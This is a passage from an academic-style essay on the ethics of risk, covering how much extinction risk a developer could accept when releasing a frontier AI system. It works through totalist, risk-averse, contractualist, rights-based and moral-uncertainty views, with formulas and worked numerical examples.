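| 0.1% | 9.0% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 8.7% | 1.4% |

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety improves by 3% a year, the highest acceptable launch risk is 3.2%. At that level, another year of work would lower the launch risk by about 0.1 percentage points, but humanity would face an equal background risk while it waited.

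Even a limit of a few percent on acceptable risk can require a long wait. If launching today carries a 20% risk, safety improves by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 29 years. Waiting that long gives humanity about a 96% chance of a good future, compared with 80% from launching at once. The corresponding wait in Bostrom's 2026 model is eight months, because that model includes deaths during the wait.

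If the background risk never goes away, humanity is certain to go extinct eventually, so in Binder's model launching even a very dangerous system is better than never launching at all. This result depends on superintelligence being the only way to end the background risk. Binder also assumes that all good futures are equally good and that there is a single decision-maker. Binder points out that a government threatened by nuclear war might put the background risk nearer 1%. It would then be willing to launch at a risk of 8.7%, when humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 0.9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 8% could then do harm by prompting that government to launch immediately.

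Nobody knows r. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses a version of Binder's condition in a model where the productivity of safety research is uncertain. Gan separates the danger of using an AI model, which continues during a pause, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which does not. In a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, full-speed development over 18 months carries a 75% chance of losing control of AI. A lab could instead spend its computing power on safety research first and then follow the original development path. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to stay within its limits on danger and delay, the chance of losing control is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not weigh the services against the risk, but on the total view they count for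 very little in comparison.

### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Waiting is more dangerous if the technology people already have could destroy them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops Aschenbrenner's earlier argument about growth into a model in which each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe. Faster progress means fewer years at each level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity needs a century to pass through a dangerous range of technology, at a risk of 0.2% a year, and is safe afterwards. Its chance of getting through is 82%, or 90% if it moves twice as fast and takes 50 years. If progress stopped halfway, the yearly risk would continue forever and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

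The model depends on there being some reason to expect that humanity will eventually reach safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that richer societies tend to spend more on protecting themselves, so risk first rises with technology and then falls. In their simulation, the risk today is about 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

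If releasing one AI system brought about the whole ten-year leap, the gain would outweigh an extinction risk of up to about 1.1% from the release itself, because 0.7 percentage points is about 1.1% of 65%. At a 2% risk, the release would do more harm than good. Few systems could bring about ten years of progress in everything, so the acceptable risk for most would be lower.

The result also holds only if the leap covers protective and dangerous technologies equally, and AI might speed up the design of pathogens more than that of vaccines. The result also concerns dangers that come from living with a technology. If the danger comes from introducing it, as with a system that may escape control when first switched on, introducing the same technologies sooner may leave the total risk unchanged, while stopping would lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge these limits and add that sufficiently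 bad policy could reverse their conclusion. In a revised version of the paper (2025), they still find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Their argument is a stronger case against general stagnation than for any particular release.

### If the danger never ends

A billion-year future requires that the yearly risk of extinction should fall to almost nothing and stay there. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works out what follows if it doesn't. Give each century of human life the value v and let each carry the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

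v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 999 centuries like this one if the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a century, but only four if it stays at 20%. Preventing extinction this century therefore doesn't save much future if the risk is high, unless later centuries are much safer. Yet people who think extinction is likely this century often take that as a reason to give its prevention overwhelming priority.

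Forecasting a shorter future for humanity greatly raises break-even risks, even when the moral theory stays the same. If the future is worth four centuries, an extra percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as losing four years, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's calculation. A release that adds a year's worth of value and doesn't change later risks has a break-even risk of 1/401, or about 0.25%, up from one in a billion.

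Thorstad finds that the best of several ways to restore the larger figure is to suppose that the present is unusually dangerous. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth three centuries, and if it lasts 50, the cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to one with the same chance on each day of a year. It makes sense for the first person to put great effort into surviving the next day, but the second will almost certainly die within the year anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

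Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Better international cooperation would help, but India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as the Indian or Chinese government has now. Thorstad also objects that Aschenbrenner's earlier growth model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most people who fear extinction fear new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this criticism doesn't apply to their current model, in which technology drives the risk. Thorstad's other objection, that societies may spend far too little on safety, still applies to it.

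However, Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI will itself end the dangerous period, as Binder assumes it will. If a company's system could make humanity safe for good, a safer launch is worth a long wait. If not, less is at stake in a catastrophe, but the company can't count a secure future among the benefits of its release, so it would be inconsistent to combine Binder's benefits with Thorstad's stakes.

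### Discounting and critical levels

Discounting reduces the value of the future in much the same way. At a yearly discount rate of 0.1%, an endless future of constant value is worth 1,000 years, and at 3% it is worth 33 years. In Binder's model, the discount rate adds to the background risk if life before the launch matters little compared with what follows. With a background risk of 0.1% and safety improving by 10% a year, a discount rate of 1% raises the limit from 0.9% to 9.5%.

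Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later, though he thinks his conclusion could survive a modest discount rate. Another reason to discount future wellbeing is that humanity may not survive to enjoy it, but the background risk already includes that possibility, so discounting for it would count it twice.

Even with a discount rate, the limit can be low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept in return for the growth that advanced AI could bring. In one case where the value of extra consumption falls fairly quickly as consumption rises, the limit is about 0.0028%, or one in 36,000.

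On the total view, any life worth living makes the world better. On a critical-level view, a new life does so only if its wellbeing is above some fixed positive level, and it contributes its wellbeing minus that level. This avoids the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. If future people have an average wellbeing of 10 and the critical level is 9, the future is worth a tenth of what it is worth on the total view, so the break-even risk for a release that benefits only people now alive rises about tenfold. A tenfold change is small when a billion years are at stake. If the critical level is 11, the future has negative value, and extinction is bad only for the people it kills.

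Many people will find that last result hard to accept, since these future people would be glad to be alive. On such views, creating many of them can even be worse than creating a few people in agony. But the example shows that the total view's very low limits depend on how good future lives will be as well as on how many there are.

### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures would contain more misery than happiness. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) considers four possible futures and two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. The last two columns of the table show how much a donation to each charity changes the probability of each future, in units of one in ten billion.

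| Future | Value | Probability now | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The Happy Future Fund makes a miserable future slightly more likely because its efforts may make the future long without making it happy. It still does well in expected value, gaining three billion units from the happy future and losing one billion from the miserable one. The Quiet End Foundation has a slightly lower expected value than doing nothing.

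If we give priority to preventing suffering, and count misery more than three times as much as an equal amount of happiness, the Happy Future Fund does harm. If we count misery even slightly more than happiness, the Quiet End Foundation is better than doing nothing. Pettigrew mentions that some people think the worst pain is more intense than the greatest pleasure, which would have a similar effect even if we gave no special priority to preventing suffering.

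These results depend heavily on the last column. Pettigrew assumes that the foundation reduces the probabilities of the happy and the miserable future by the same amount, although the happy one is a thousand times as likely. A catastrophe that struck at random would reduce each probability in proportion to its size. With the same values, misery would then have to count about 2,000 times as much as happiness before extinction was preferable.

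A view that gives priority to reducing suffering can reverse the break-even formula for an AI release. If a success would spread misery and a catastrophe would prevent it, a higher risk of extinction makes the release look better. But a release could also fail by producing AI that disempowers people without killing them. That could cause lasting misery, so someone who holds this view has strong reason to set a strict limit on the probability of such an outcome.

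### Risk aversion

Pettigrew's main argument works even if suffering counts for no more than happiness. It begins with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. She can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but Pettigrew thinks she can rationally choose the first.

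The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits this. In her theory, an option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus the gain from each step up to a better one, with each gain multiplied by R(x), where x is the probability of an outcome at least that good. If R(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected value. If R(x) = x^1.5, a probability of one half counts as only 0.35, so the gamble is worth 35 certain species to Sheila.

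Pettigrew applies the theory to the charities. The slope of x^1.5 is 1.5 near certainty, so extra probability of avoiding the miserable future is multiplied by 1.5. Near a probability of one in a million the slope is 0.0015, so extra probability of the happy future counts for almost nothing. The Happy Future Fund's gain shrinks from three billion units to 4.5 million, while its loss grows from one billion to 1.5 billion. This makes it worse than doing nothing, and the Quiet End Foundation becomes the best option. On these figures, far milder risk aversion would also make the Happy Future Fund worse than doing nothing, since its gain falls below its loss at an exponent of about 1.08.

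The argument so far applies only to risk-averse people. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew describes a mountaineer leading seven others on a rope, who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section where a fall would badly injure them all. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad injury would be, but three are risk-averse enough to want to go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should go down, and infers that anyone who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Because many people are risk-averse, even a donor who is comfortable with risk might then have to choose the Quiet End Foundation.

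Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think the mountaineer should go down for a simpler reason, that the others haven't consented to a serious risk of injury. They also argue that the principle breaks down for future people, because present choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a child you had in your twenties would grow up cautious and have a life that was a gamble, while a different child you had in your thirties would grow up bold and have a secure life. Whichever child you had, that child's attitude to risk would have favoured the other choice. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *longtermism risk and extinction*, accepts Pettigrew's conclusion for risk-averse donors but argues that a utilitarian has no intrinsic reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk.

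Even a very cautious person has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of a miserable future by making a good future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Working against permanent totalitarianism would be one way to make a good future more likely. They add that realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or reckless AI development, would probably also increase the chance of lasting misery.

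The table's last column also matters here, because if extinction removed each future in proportion to its probability, the loss of the mediocre futures would be about a thousand times as large as the benefit of avoiding misery, even with R(x) = x^1.5. Pettigrew calls the probabilities speculative and considers other ways to avoid the conclusion, for instance that art and science add value to a happy future with no matching loss in a miserable one, but he finds these a little ad hoc. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

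If extinction is the worst thing that can happen, risk aversion only makes the limit stricter. In the invented case with a gain of 1 and a loss of 999, R(x) = x^1.5 lowers the break-even risk from 0.1% to about 0.067%. Pettigrew's reversal appears only when something worse than extinction is possible. A cautious company that holds the total view would therefore need to estimate how a release changes the chances of both lasting misery and extinction.

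## Working out what is acceptable if people have rights against being put at risk

The calculations so far let a benefit to one person make up for a risk to another. Many people think morality doesn't allow this so freely. If a woman has a right not to be killed, nobody can override it by showing that her death would make her neighbours richer. On such views, a developer has to justify a release to each person it puts at risk, even if the total expected benefits outweigh the total expected harms.

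A right not to be killed clearly forbids shooting someone, but it is much less clear whether it forbids an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, considers the strictest answer, that people may do nothing that raises the chance of another person's death. This would forbid driving, since anyone who drives through a town becomes slightly more likely to kill one of its residents, and in Hansson's view it would make human society impossible.

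Anyone who says that the right against being put at risk lapses below some small probability has to find that probability. Hansson borrows an argument from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that in the traditional theory of rights, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. The theory sets no minimum harm, and it gives no more reason to expect a minimum probability. A limit of one in a million may be a sensible choice for a company, but it isn't derived from anyone's rights.

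Hansson prefers to start from the idea that nobody may put others at risk without a special justification, and then ask what counts as one. Philosophers have given several answers, which require very different things of a developer.

### Asking for consent

A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing its risks can't complain that the surgeon exposed them to those risks. Van de Poel notes that some ethicists have proposed applying the same principle of informed consent to technology. A developer can apply it to harms that fall only on its users, for example by limiting an experimental system to volunteers. But a catastrophe would kill users and non-users alike. If one person in a million refused, 8,000 people would have refused, and the developer would have no way to spare them the risk. Infants and people not yet born couldn't give or refuse consent.

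Hansson objects that if we needed consent from everyone we put at risk, we could all veto our neighbours' driving and heating, and the result would be a stalemate. Withholding a frontier AI system can also put people at risk without their consent, if it would have helped to cure their diseases. This is a reason against a stalemate over frontier AI, even though some people might welcome one.

A weaker requirement is to give people a fair chance to avoid the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism describes city officials who have to remove hazardous waste, which will release some dangerous chemicals. The officials put up barriers and warn every household, and anyone who stays indoors will be safe. If a resident climbs over a barrier out of curiosity and damages her lungs, she can't reasonably blame the officials. An AI company can also warn people by publishing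 its risk estimates, but they can't protect themselves from human extinction by taking a precaution like staying indoors.

The remaining possibility is to ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Hansson doubts that this settles much, because people follow different rules for decisions under risk and would agree to different things. If they all agreed because they followed the same rule, that rule would determine which risks are acceptable, and their consent would add nothing.

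### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson builds his own criterion in steps. A rule that permits any risk outweighed by its total benefits would let some people exploit others. A rule that requires each activity to benefit everyone it puts at risk would still forbid driving, because most of the people a driver endangers gain nothing from that person's driving. But they do gain from an arrangement in which everybody may drive. The exchange can also be less direct, as when one factory pollutes a woman's neighbourhood to make something she never uses, while another pollutes someone else's neighbourhood to make something she does use.

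Hansson judges the imposition of a risk on a person by whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to her advantage. He adds that the system must be equitable. Otherwise, a protected class could take most of the benefits and leave workers in dangerous jobs only marginally better off than they would be outside society.

In the earlier invented example, a release adds a year to people's lives if it succeeds and kills everyone if it fails. The break-even risk was 2.4% for someone with 40 years left, and it is 1/71, or 1.4%, for someone with 70 years left. A villager whom the new medicine will never reach gains nothing, so no risk is low enough for her. If the release by itself has to benefit everyone, the acceptable risk is the lowest break-even risk that anyone has, which here is zero.

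A company could reply that Hansson's criterion applies to the whole system, and that the villager benefits from modern technology in other ways. Suppose technology has given her ten extra years of life and she has 40 years left. A 5% risk of extinction shortens her life by two years on average, so she still gains eight years overall. The same argument would excuse almost any release. The requirement of equity should rule this argument out, but Hansson calls the criterion preliminary and does not explain how to measure a fair share. The most natural reading is that the company has to offer the villager something in return for the new risk, such as the medicine or part of the profits, and can't count benefits she already had.

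### Options, repair and arbitrary power

Van de Poel also lists principles based on how a risk affects people's lives and their standing with whoever imposes it. John Oberdiek requires that the risk not infringe people's autonomy, including the options open to them. A hidden mine takes away a safe path across a field even if nobody steps on it. Similarly, a dangerous AI release takes away the option of living without that danger, even if it turns out well. This explains why people might object to a gamble that succeeded. But almost every technology removes some safe option, and the principle, as van de Poel states it, doesn't specify how much loss of autonomy is too much.

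Madeleine Hayenhjelm's condition, that somebody could reverse, repair or compensate for the harm, is a useful test for most products. A system that its developer can withdraw meets it more easily than one that anybody can download and keep. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, but a company could try paying people in advance. As an invented example, if each of 8 billion people wanted $2,000 to accept a 0.1% risk of death, the company would owe $16 trillion. But such payments would be closer to buying people's consent than to repairing a harm.

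Irreversibility could also support a weaker requirement. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro asks whether it is better to build AI that follows moral rules or AI that is reliably safe. He concludes that we should favour safety, at least until we have removed as much uncertainty as possible, because safety measures are usually reversible and extreme harms often are not. Applied to a release, this supports waiting and doing more tests, but does not rule out releasing the system eventually.

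Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm require that whoever imposes a risk not have arbitrary power over other people's safe options. This principle is as much about who may decide for the public as about the size of the risk. A company that could release whatever it liked would violate it even at a risk of 0.001%, however carefully the company behaved, but might satisfy it at a higher risk if the people affected had effective ways to stop the company.

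### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism holds that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so small objections don't add up to a large one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of Ann, who has a terminal illness. Saving her comes before preventing any number of other people's headaches, because no single headache is nearly as bad as her death.

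Contractualists disagree about what each person may object to when nobody knows what will happen. Rüger retells an example from Frick (2015), *Contractualism and social risk*, in which a million children will all die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save them but will leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

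The *ex post* approach is based on who ends up harmed. If doctors use the riskier vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and a child who dies has a much stronger objection than one with a paralysed leg, so on this approach the doctors should choose the safer vaccine. The *ex ante* approach, which Frick defends, is based on each child's prospects beforehand. Rüger puts a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child and the safer one only 8. A doctor with just one child to treat would choose the riskier vaccine, and Frick argues that a doctor with a million should do the same, because it is still the best choice for each of them.

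Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it. Suppose a third vaccine is certain to fail in 1,000 children with a particular gene. If the doctors know which children have the gene, the *ex ante* approach forbids the vaccine, because those children would have no chance of survival. If a computer failure has destroyed the test results, each child has a 0.1% chance of dying as far as anyone knows, and the approach permits the vaccine. Rüger can't see why losing the test results should make the vaccine permissible.

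The same objection applies to AI companies. A company would find it easier to justify releasing a system that would mainly endanger certain groups of people if it had never looked into who they were. Frick's position does not excuse deliberate ignorance, since he relies on justifiable limits to what anyone must spend on finding out. The moral question therefore includes how much a company ought to spend on identifying these groups before a release.

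*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualists also have trouble explaining why the victims of a justified risk deserve compensation. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third approach, which discounts people's objections to a risk when the harm is objectively unlikely, but not when it only seems unlikely because we lack information. This could be much stricter on AI. If a finished system either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, the company's 0.1% may largely reflect its ignorance, and people's objections would then keep much of their force.

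### A release that treats everyone alike

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release gives everyone a 0.1% chance of death and otherwise an extra year of life. Someone with 40 years left loses 0.04 years on average from the risk and gains almost a full year from the benefit. The release is in everyone's interest beforehand, so it is permissible *ex ante*. The highest risk that would still be in the interest of someone with 40 years left is again 2.4%.

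The *ex post* answer depends on whether people would die independently of one another or all together. If the deaths were independent, for instance because of rare errors in medical advice, about eight million people would die, each losing 40 years so that others could gain one. The approach forbids this release, and would forbid it even if each person's risk were one in a billion, which would kill about eight people. But if the system either kills everyone or kills nobody, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies, and *ex post* contractualists must decide how to weigh objections that will probably never arise. If they discount an objection by the probability that anyone will have it, their limit for extinction is also 2.4%.

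The disagreement therefore makes little difference to extinction, though it matters a great deal for vaccines. The result is still disturbing, because this kind of *ex post* contractualist would permit a 2% chance of killing everyone but forbid a release likely to kill eight people. The number of deaths doesn't matter under either approach, and a person's objection to dying is equally strong whether they die alone or with everyone else.

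Ignoring how many people are on each side can also favour recklessness. Suppose that only one person in the world, who has 40 years left, would get Bostrom's 1,400-year life and nobody else would gain anything. At a 90% risk of extinction, this person still gains 100 years on average, while anyone else with 40 years left loses 36. If only the strongest claim on each side counts, the company should go ahead.

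Derek Parfit made a similar objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on contractualism discusses. If Blue and a million other people will all die at 30, contractualists seem to prefer giving Blue 40 more years over giving everyone, including Blue, five more years each. Contractualists could let people combine their objections, as Parfit would, but that gives up a central part of the theory. They could also hold that putting people at risk needs a stronger justification than withholding a benefit. The limit on acceptable risk would then depend on how much stronger that justification must be.

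People also differ in how cautious they are, and Scharding (2020) argues that some could reasonably reject the thresholds that contractualists propose. In Buchak's theory, someone whose attitude to risk is R(x) = x^1.5 would accept at most a 1.6% risk for the extra year, instead of 2.4%. Scharding proposes using the population's average attitude to risk, but anyone more cautious than average would still face a larger risk than they would choose.

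### Strict prohibitions and combined risks

Absolutist theories forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, however much good they would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply such a prohibition under uncertainty. The first is to forbid any act that has a chance above zero of killing an innocent person, which rules out almost everything. The second is to forbid an act only when the agent is certain it will kill. This rules out almost nothing, and a company could release a system that was 99% likely to kill everyone if the benefits were large enough. The third is to forbid acts whose probability of killing is above some cut-off between zero and certainty.

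Cut-offs lead to the problem that Smith and Jackson (2006) raised in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, which the marksman and the two skiers illustrated earlier. Suppose a company must not run more than a 1% risk of killing innocent people, and has two systems ready to release, with independent risks of 0.6% each. Two independent risks of p combine to give 2p − p², so releasing both systems carries a risk of almost 1.2%. The cut-off therefore permits each release taken separately, whether or not the other goes ahead, but forbids releasing both as a package.

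One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty attributes to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, is to apply the cut-off to each person at risk separately. The skiers are two different people, and neither faces too high a risk of wrongful death. Criminal courts could pass the same test, since they will certainly punish some innocent people but may put each innocent person at only a small risk. This reply helps AI companies much less, because repeated dangerous releases would threaten the same eight billion people each time.

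Huemer also thinks the reply has terrible implications in some cases. Suppose the cut-off is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can fire a missile at one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, and kill a million innocent people. Nobody in the cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the reply implies that the soldier should fire the missile.

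The cut-off could instead apply to the total risk from everything an agent does, so that each release uses up part of an allowance. Huemer objects that one jury might then need to be 95% sure of a defendant's guilt and another 99% sure, just because the second had already risked convicting an innocent person in an earlier trial. Likewise, an established AI company would have to meet a stricter standard than a newcomer with an identical system. A single allowance for the whole industry would avoid this. It makes some sense for extinction, because people have good reason to care about the total risk. But reckless companies could use up the allowance first, and somebody would have to decide how to divide it.

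In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney proposes judging each choice on its own. A marksman who hits both skiers with one bullet has still made two choices if he could have shot them separately. If he could only shoot both or neither, he has made one choice, and he may not fire. Tarsney admits this is extremely counterintuitive. On this view, a company could release two systems as a package if it was also able to release them separately, but not if they only worked together.

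Tarsney also has an argument for where to put the cut-off. Suppose you might have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a match. Suppose also that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary disappointment. If there is at least a 50% chance that you promised, then for any level of value, painting is at least as likely as going to the match to produce at least that much value, and for some levels it is more likely. You should therefore paint, whatever your attitude to risk.

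This cut-off isn't arbitrary, but it is very high. It rules out releasing a system that is as likely as not to kill everyone, which few developers would do anyway. Tarsney allows for stricter principles, especially for serious wrongs such as punishing an innocent person.

Absolutists could also ignore very small probabilities, a strategy Barrington (2022) discusses in *Deontological decision theory*. But any risk can be divided into parts that each look small. A company could describe a 1% risk of catastrophe as a hundred separate routes to catastrophe with a risk of 0.01% each, and ignore them all.

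Tarsney doubts absolutism itself because of a chain of cases. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. Then a thousand people may each do so, although the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is about 99.996%. If a thousand people may do it, so may one person on a thousand occasions, or all at once by pressing a single button. It is then hard to see why it should matter if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if the person pressing the button knows their names. In this last case, the person knowingly kills ten innocent people to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, but none is obviously wrong.

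Huemer's solution is to give rights a large but finite weight. If violating a right for certain has weight W, a probability p of violating it has weight pW, and combining acts no longer leads to a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a variant that still forbids killing an innocent person for certain, however many lives that would save. Killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, while the value of saving lives approaches 100 but never exceeds it as the number saved grows. Saving enough lives can therefore justify a risk of killing an innocent person, provided the risk is below 10%.

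This gives a company a numerical limit on risk, but the limit depends heavily on how killings add up. For extinction, it would be 10% if killing everyone counted as a single violation, and about one in 80 billion if each of eight billion deaths counted for −1,000. Once someone has made these choices, the calculation is much like the break-even formula, with a loss that includes the wrong of killing as well as its consequences.

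### Which views give a number

The table shows what each view implies for the hypothetical release that adds a year to people's lives if it succeeds and kills everyone if it fails.

| View | What it gives a developer | Result for the invented release |
|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante* contractualism | A number | 2.4% if everyone has 40 years left |
| *Ex post* contractualism | A number, if improbable objections count for less | Also 2.4% |
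| Hansson's criterion | A possible ceiling for each person, and a duty to share benefits fairly | 1.4% for someone with 70 years left, zero for someone who gains nothing |
| Rights with finite weight | A number, once someone has chosen the weights | Anything from 10% to almost zero |
| Informed consent | A procedure | Everyone has to agree |
| Freedom from arbitrary power | A procedure | Other people must be able to stop the release |
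| Autonomy | Neither | A reason against release, of uncertain strength |
| Reversal, repair or compensation | Neither | No release at any risk above zero |
| Strict prohibition with a cut-off | Neither, until someone supplies the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off |

Making the loss l in the break-even formula very large can't capture a procedural view. Someone who requires consent could allow a 5% risk that everyone had agreed to and forbid a 0.001% risk that nobody had agreed to. No single ratio of loss to gain gives both answers, so a company can't satisfy this view just by making its system safer.

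## Combining the theories by expected choiceworthiness

A 50% risk of catastrophe can be acceptable if we count only people alive today. If we also count future generations, a 0.1% risk can be too high, and some rights-based views allow almost no risk. A company unsure which view is right needs a way to combine them.

The best-known way is to take an average. For each option, the company multiplies its choiceworthiness according to each theory by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. If cᵢ is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory, the total for A is

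Σ cᵢ · CWᵢ(A)

Philosophers call this rule maximizing expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and Ord (2018) remarked in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that people often treated it as the default but had offered little argument for it.

### Moral doubt and other doubt

MacAskill and colleagues think the obvious alternative, following whichever theory seems most likely, can be reckless. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is fine. If they follow the more likely theory, they choose A and accept a 49% chance of a grave wrong to avoid a 51% chance of a slight one.

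This suggests that the size of a possible wrong should count, but it doesn't show how much. To work that out, MacAskill and colleagues compare moral uncertainty with empirical uncertainty. Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether a chicken is a person. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a matter of fact, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral question. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, what she should eat could depend on which kind she had, and finding out might be worth great effort. MacAskill and colleagues find this bizarre. Since averaging is the standard rule for doubts about facts, they propose it for moral doubts as well.

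An AI company could easily be in Sophie's position. It may be unsure how bad it would be if AI systems replaced humanity, and may not know how much of its doubt is about what those systems would experience and how much is about what makes a future good.

We can assign probabilities to moral theories even if, as some object, each theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The claim that the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7 is also either necessarily true or necessarily false, but someone who hasn't worked out the digit should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7.

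The argument for averaging across moral theories is only as strong as the case for averaging under factual uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and say that if Buchak's risk-weighted theory were right for ordinary gambles, it would be right for moral theories too. Anyone who rejects all averaging when other people's lives are at stake therefore has no reason to average across moral theories in those cases.

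### A limit weighted by credence and stakes

Applied to a release, the rule leads to a formula for the highest acceptable risk. According to theory i, releasing is better than not releasing by

(1 − p)bᵢ − p·lᵢ = Sᵢ(pᵢ* − p)

where Sᵢ = bᵢ + lᵢ is the stakes and pᵢ* = bᵢ/Sᵢ is the break-even risk. Multiplying by the credences and adding up, releasing is the better option if Σ cᵢ·Sᵢ(pᵢ* − p) is above zero. This means that p must be below

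Σ cᵢ·Sᵢ·pᵢ* / Σ cᵢ·Sᵢ

The combined limit is an average of the theories' break-even risks, with each theory weighted by its credence multiplied by its stakes.

Suppose a company divides its credence among three views. All the numbers are invented.

| View | Credence | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existing-people view | 0.4 | 50% |
| Future-generations view | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| Rights view | 0.3 | One in a million |

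If the stakes are the same on all three views, the combined limit is 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.0001%, or about 20%. The two strict views, with a total credence of 0.6, would forbid even a 1% risk. The limit is still high because taking a 1% risk would lose only about a hundredth of the stakes on each of them, while cancelling the release would lose nearly half the stakes on the existing-people view.

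Multiplying the stakes on the future-generations view by 1,000, with the other two views unchanged, gives that view 99.8% of the weight and lowers the limit to about 0.17%. If its stakes kept rising, the limit would approach 0.1%, the break-even risk under that view alone.

The credences and break-even risks are the same in both cases. The limit fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier value because of a different judgment about how much is at stake on one theory compared with the others. By contrast, cutting the credence in the future-generations view tenfold, from 0.3 to 0.03, and giving the difference to the existing-people view would raise the limit only from 0.17% to 1.2%. The choice of scale therefore deserves more of a company's time than its credences do.

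### Finding something the theories agree on

Break-even risks contain no information about stakes, so the company has to compare the stakes in some other way.

Comparing value across two theories is easiest if they differ on a single point. For example, one form of utilitarianism might count only humans and another every sentient creature. It is natural to say that a human life has the same value on both, and that the second adds the value of animals. MacAskill and colleagues think the same kind of comparison works between a utilitarianism that counts only people now alive and one that counts everybody, because the two agree about choices that affect only people now alive.

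In the running example, suppose that a successful release benefits only people now alive, so the existing-people and future-generations views agree on the gain, which we can set to 1. The break-even risk is the gain divided by the stakes, so the stakes are 1/0.5 = 2 on the existing-people view and 1/0.001 = 1,000, or 500 times as high, on the future-generations view.

If the gain also had the same value under the rights view as under the other two, the rights view's stakes would be a million, and the combined limit would fall to about one in 300,000. If the company instead assumed that the catastrophe is equally bad under all three views, the stakes would be about 2, 1 and 1, and the limit would be 29%, more than 80,000 times as high.

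The existing-people and future-generations views disagree only about how bad extinction would be, so it is far more plausible to assume that they agree about the gain than that they agree about the loss. Neither assumption is obviously right for the rights view. Someone who holds it may think that benefits matter as much as others suppose, but that killing is far worse than other people suppose. Or they may think that killing is about as bad as others suppose, but that benefits hardly count as a reason to risk it. Both positions are consistent with a break-even risk of one in a million.

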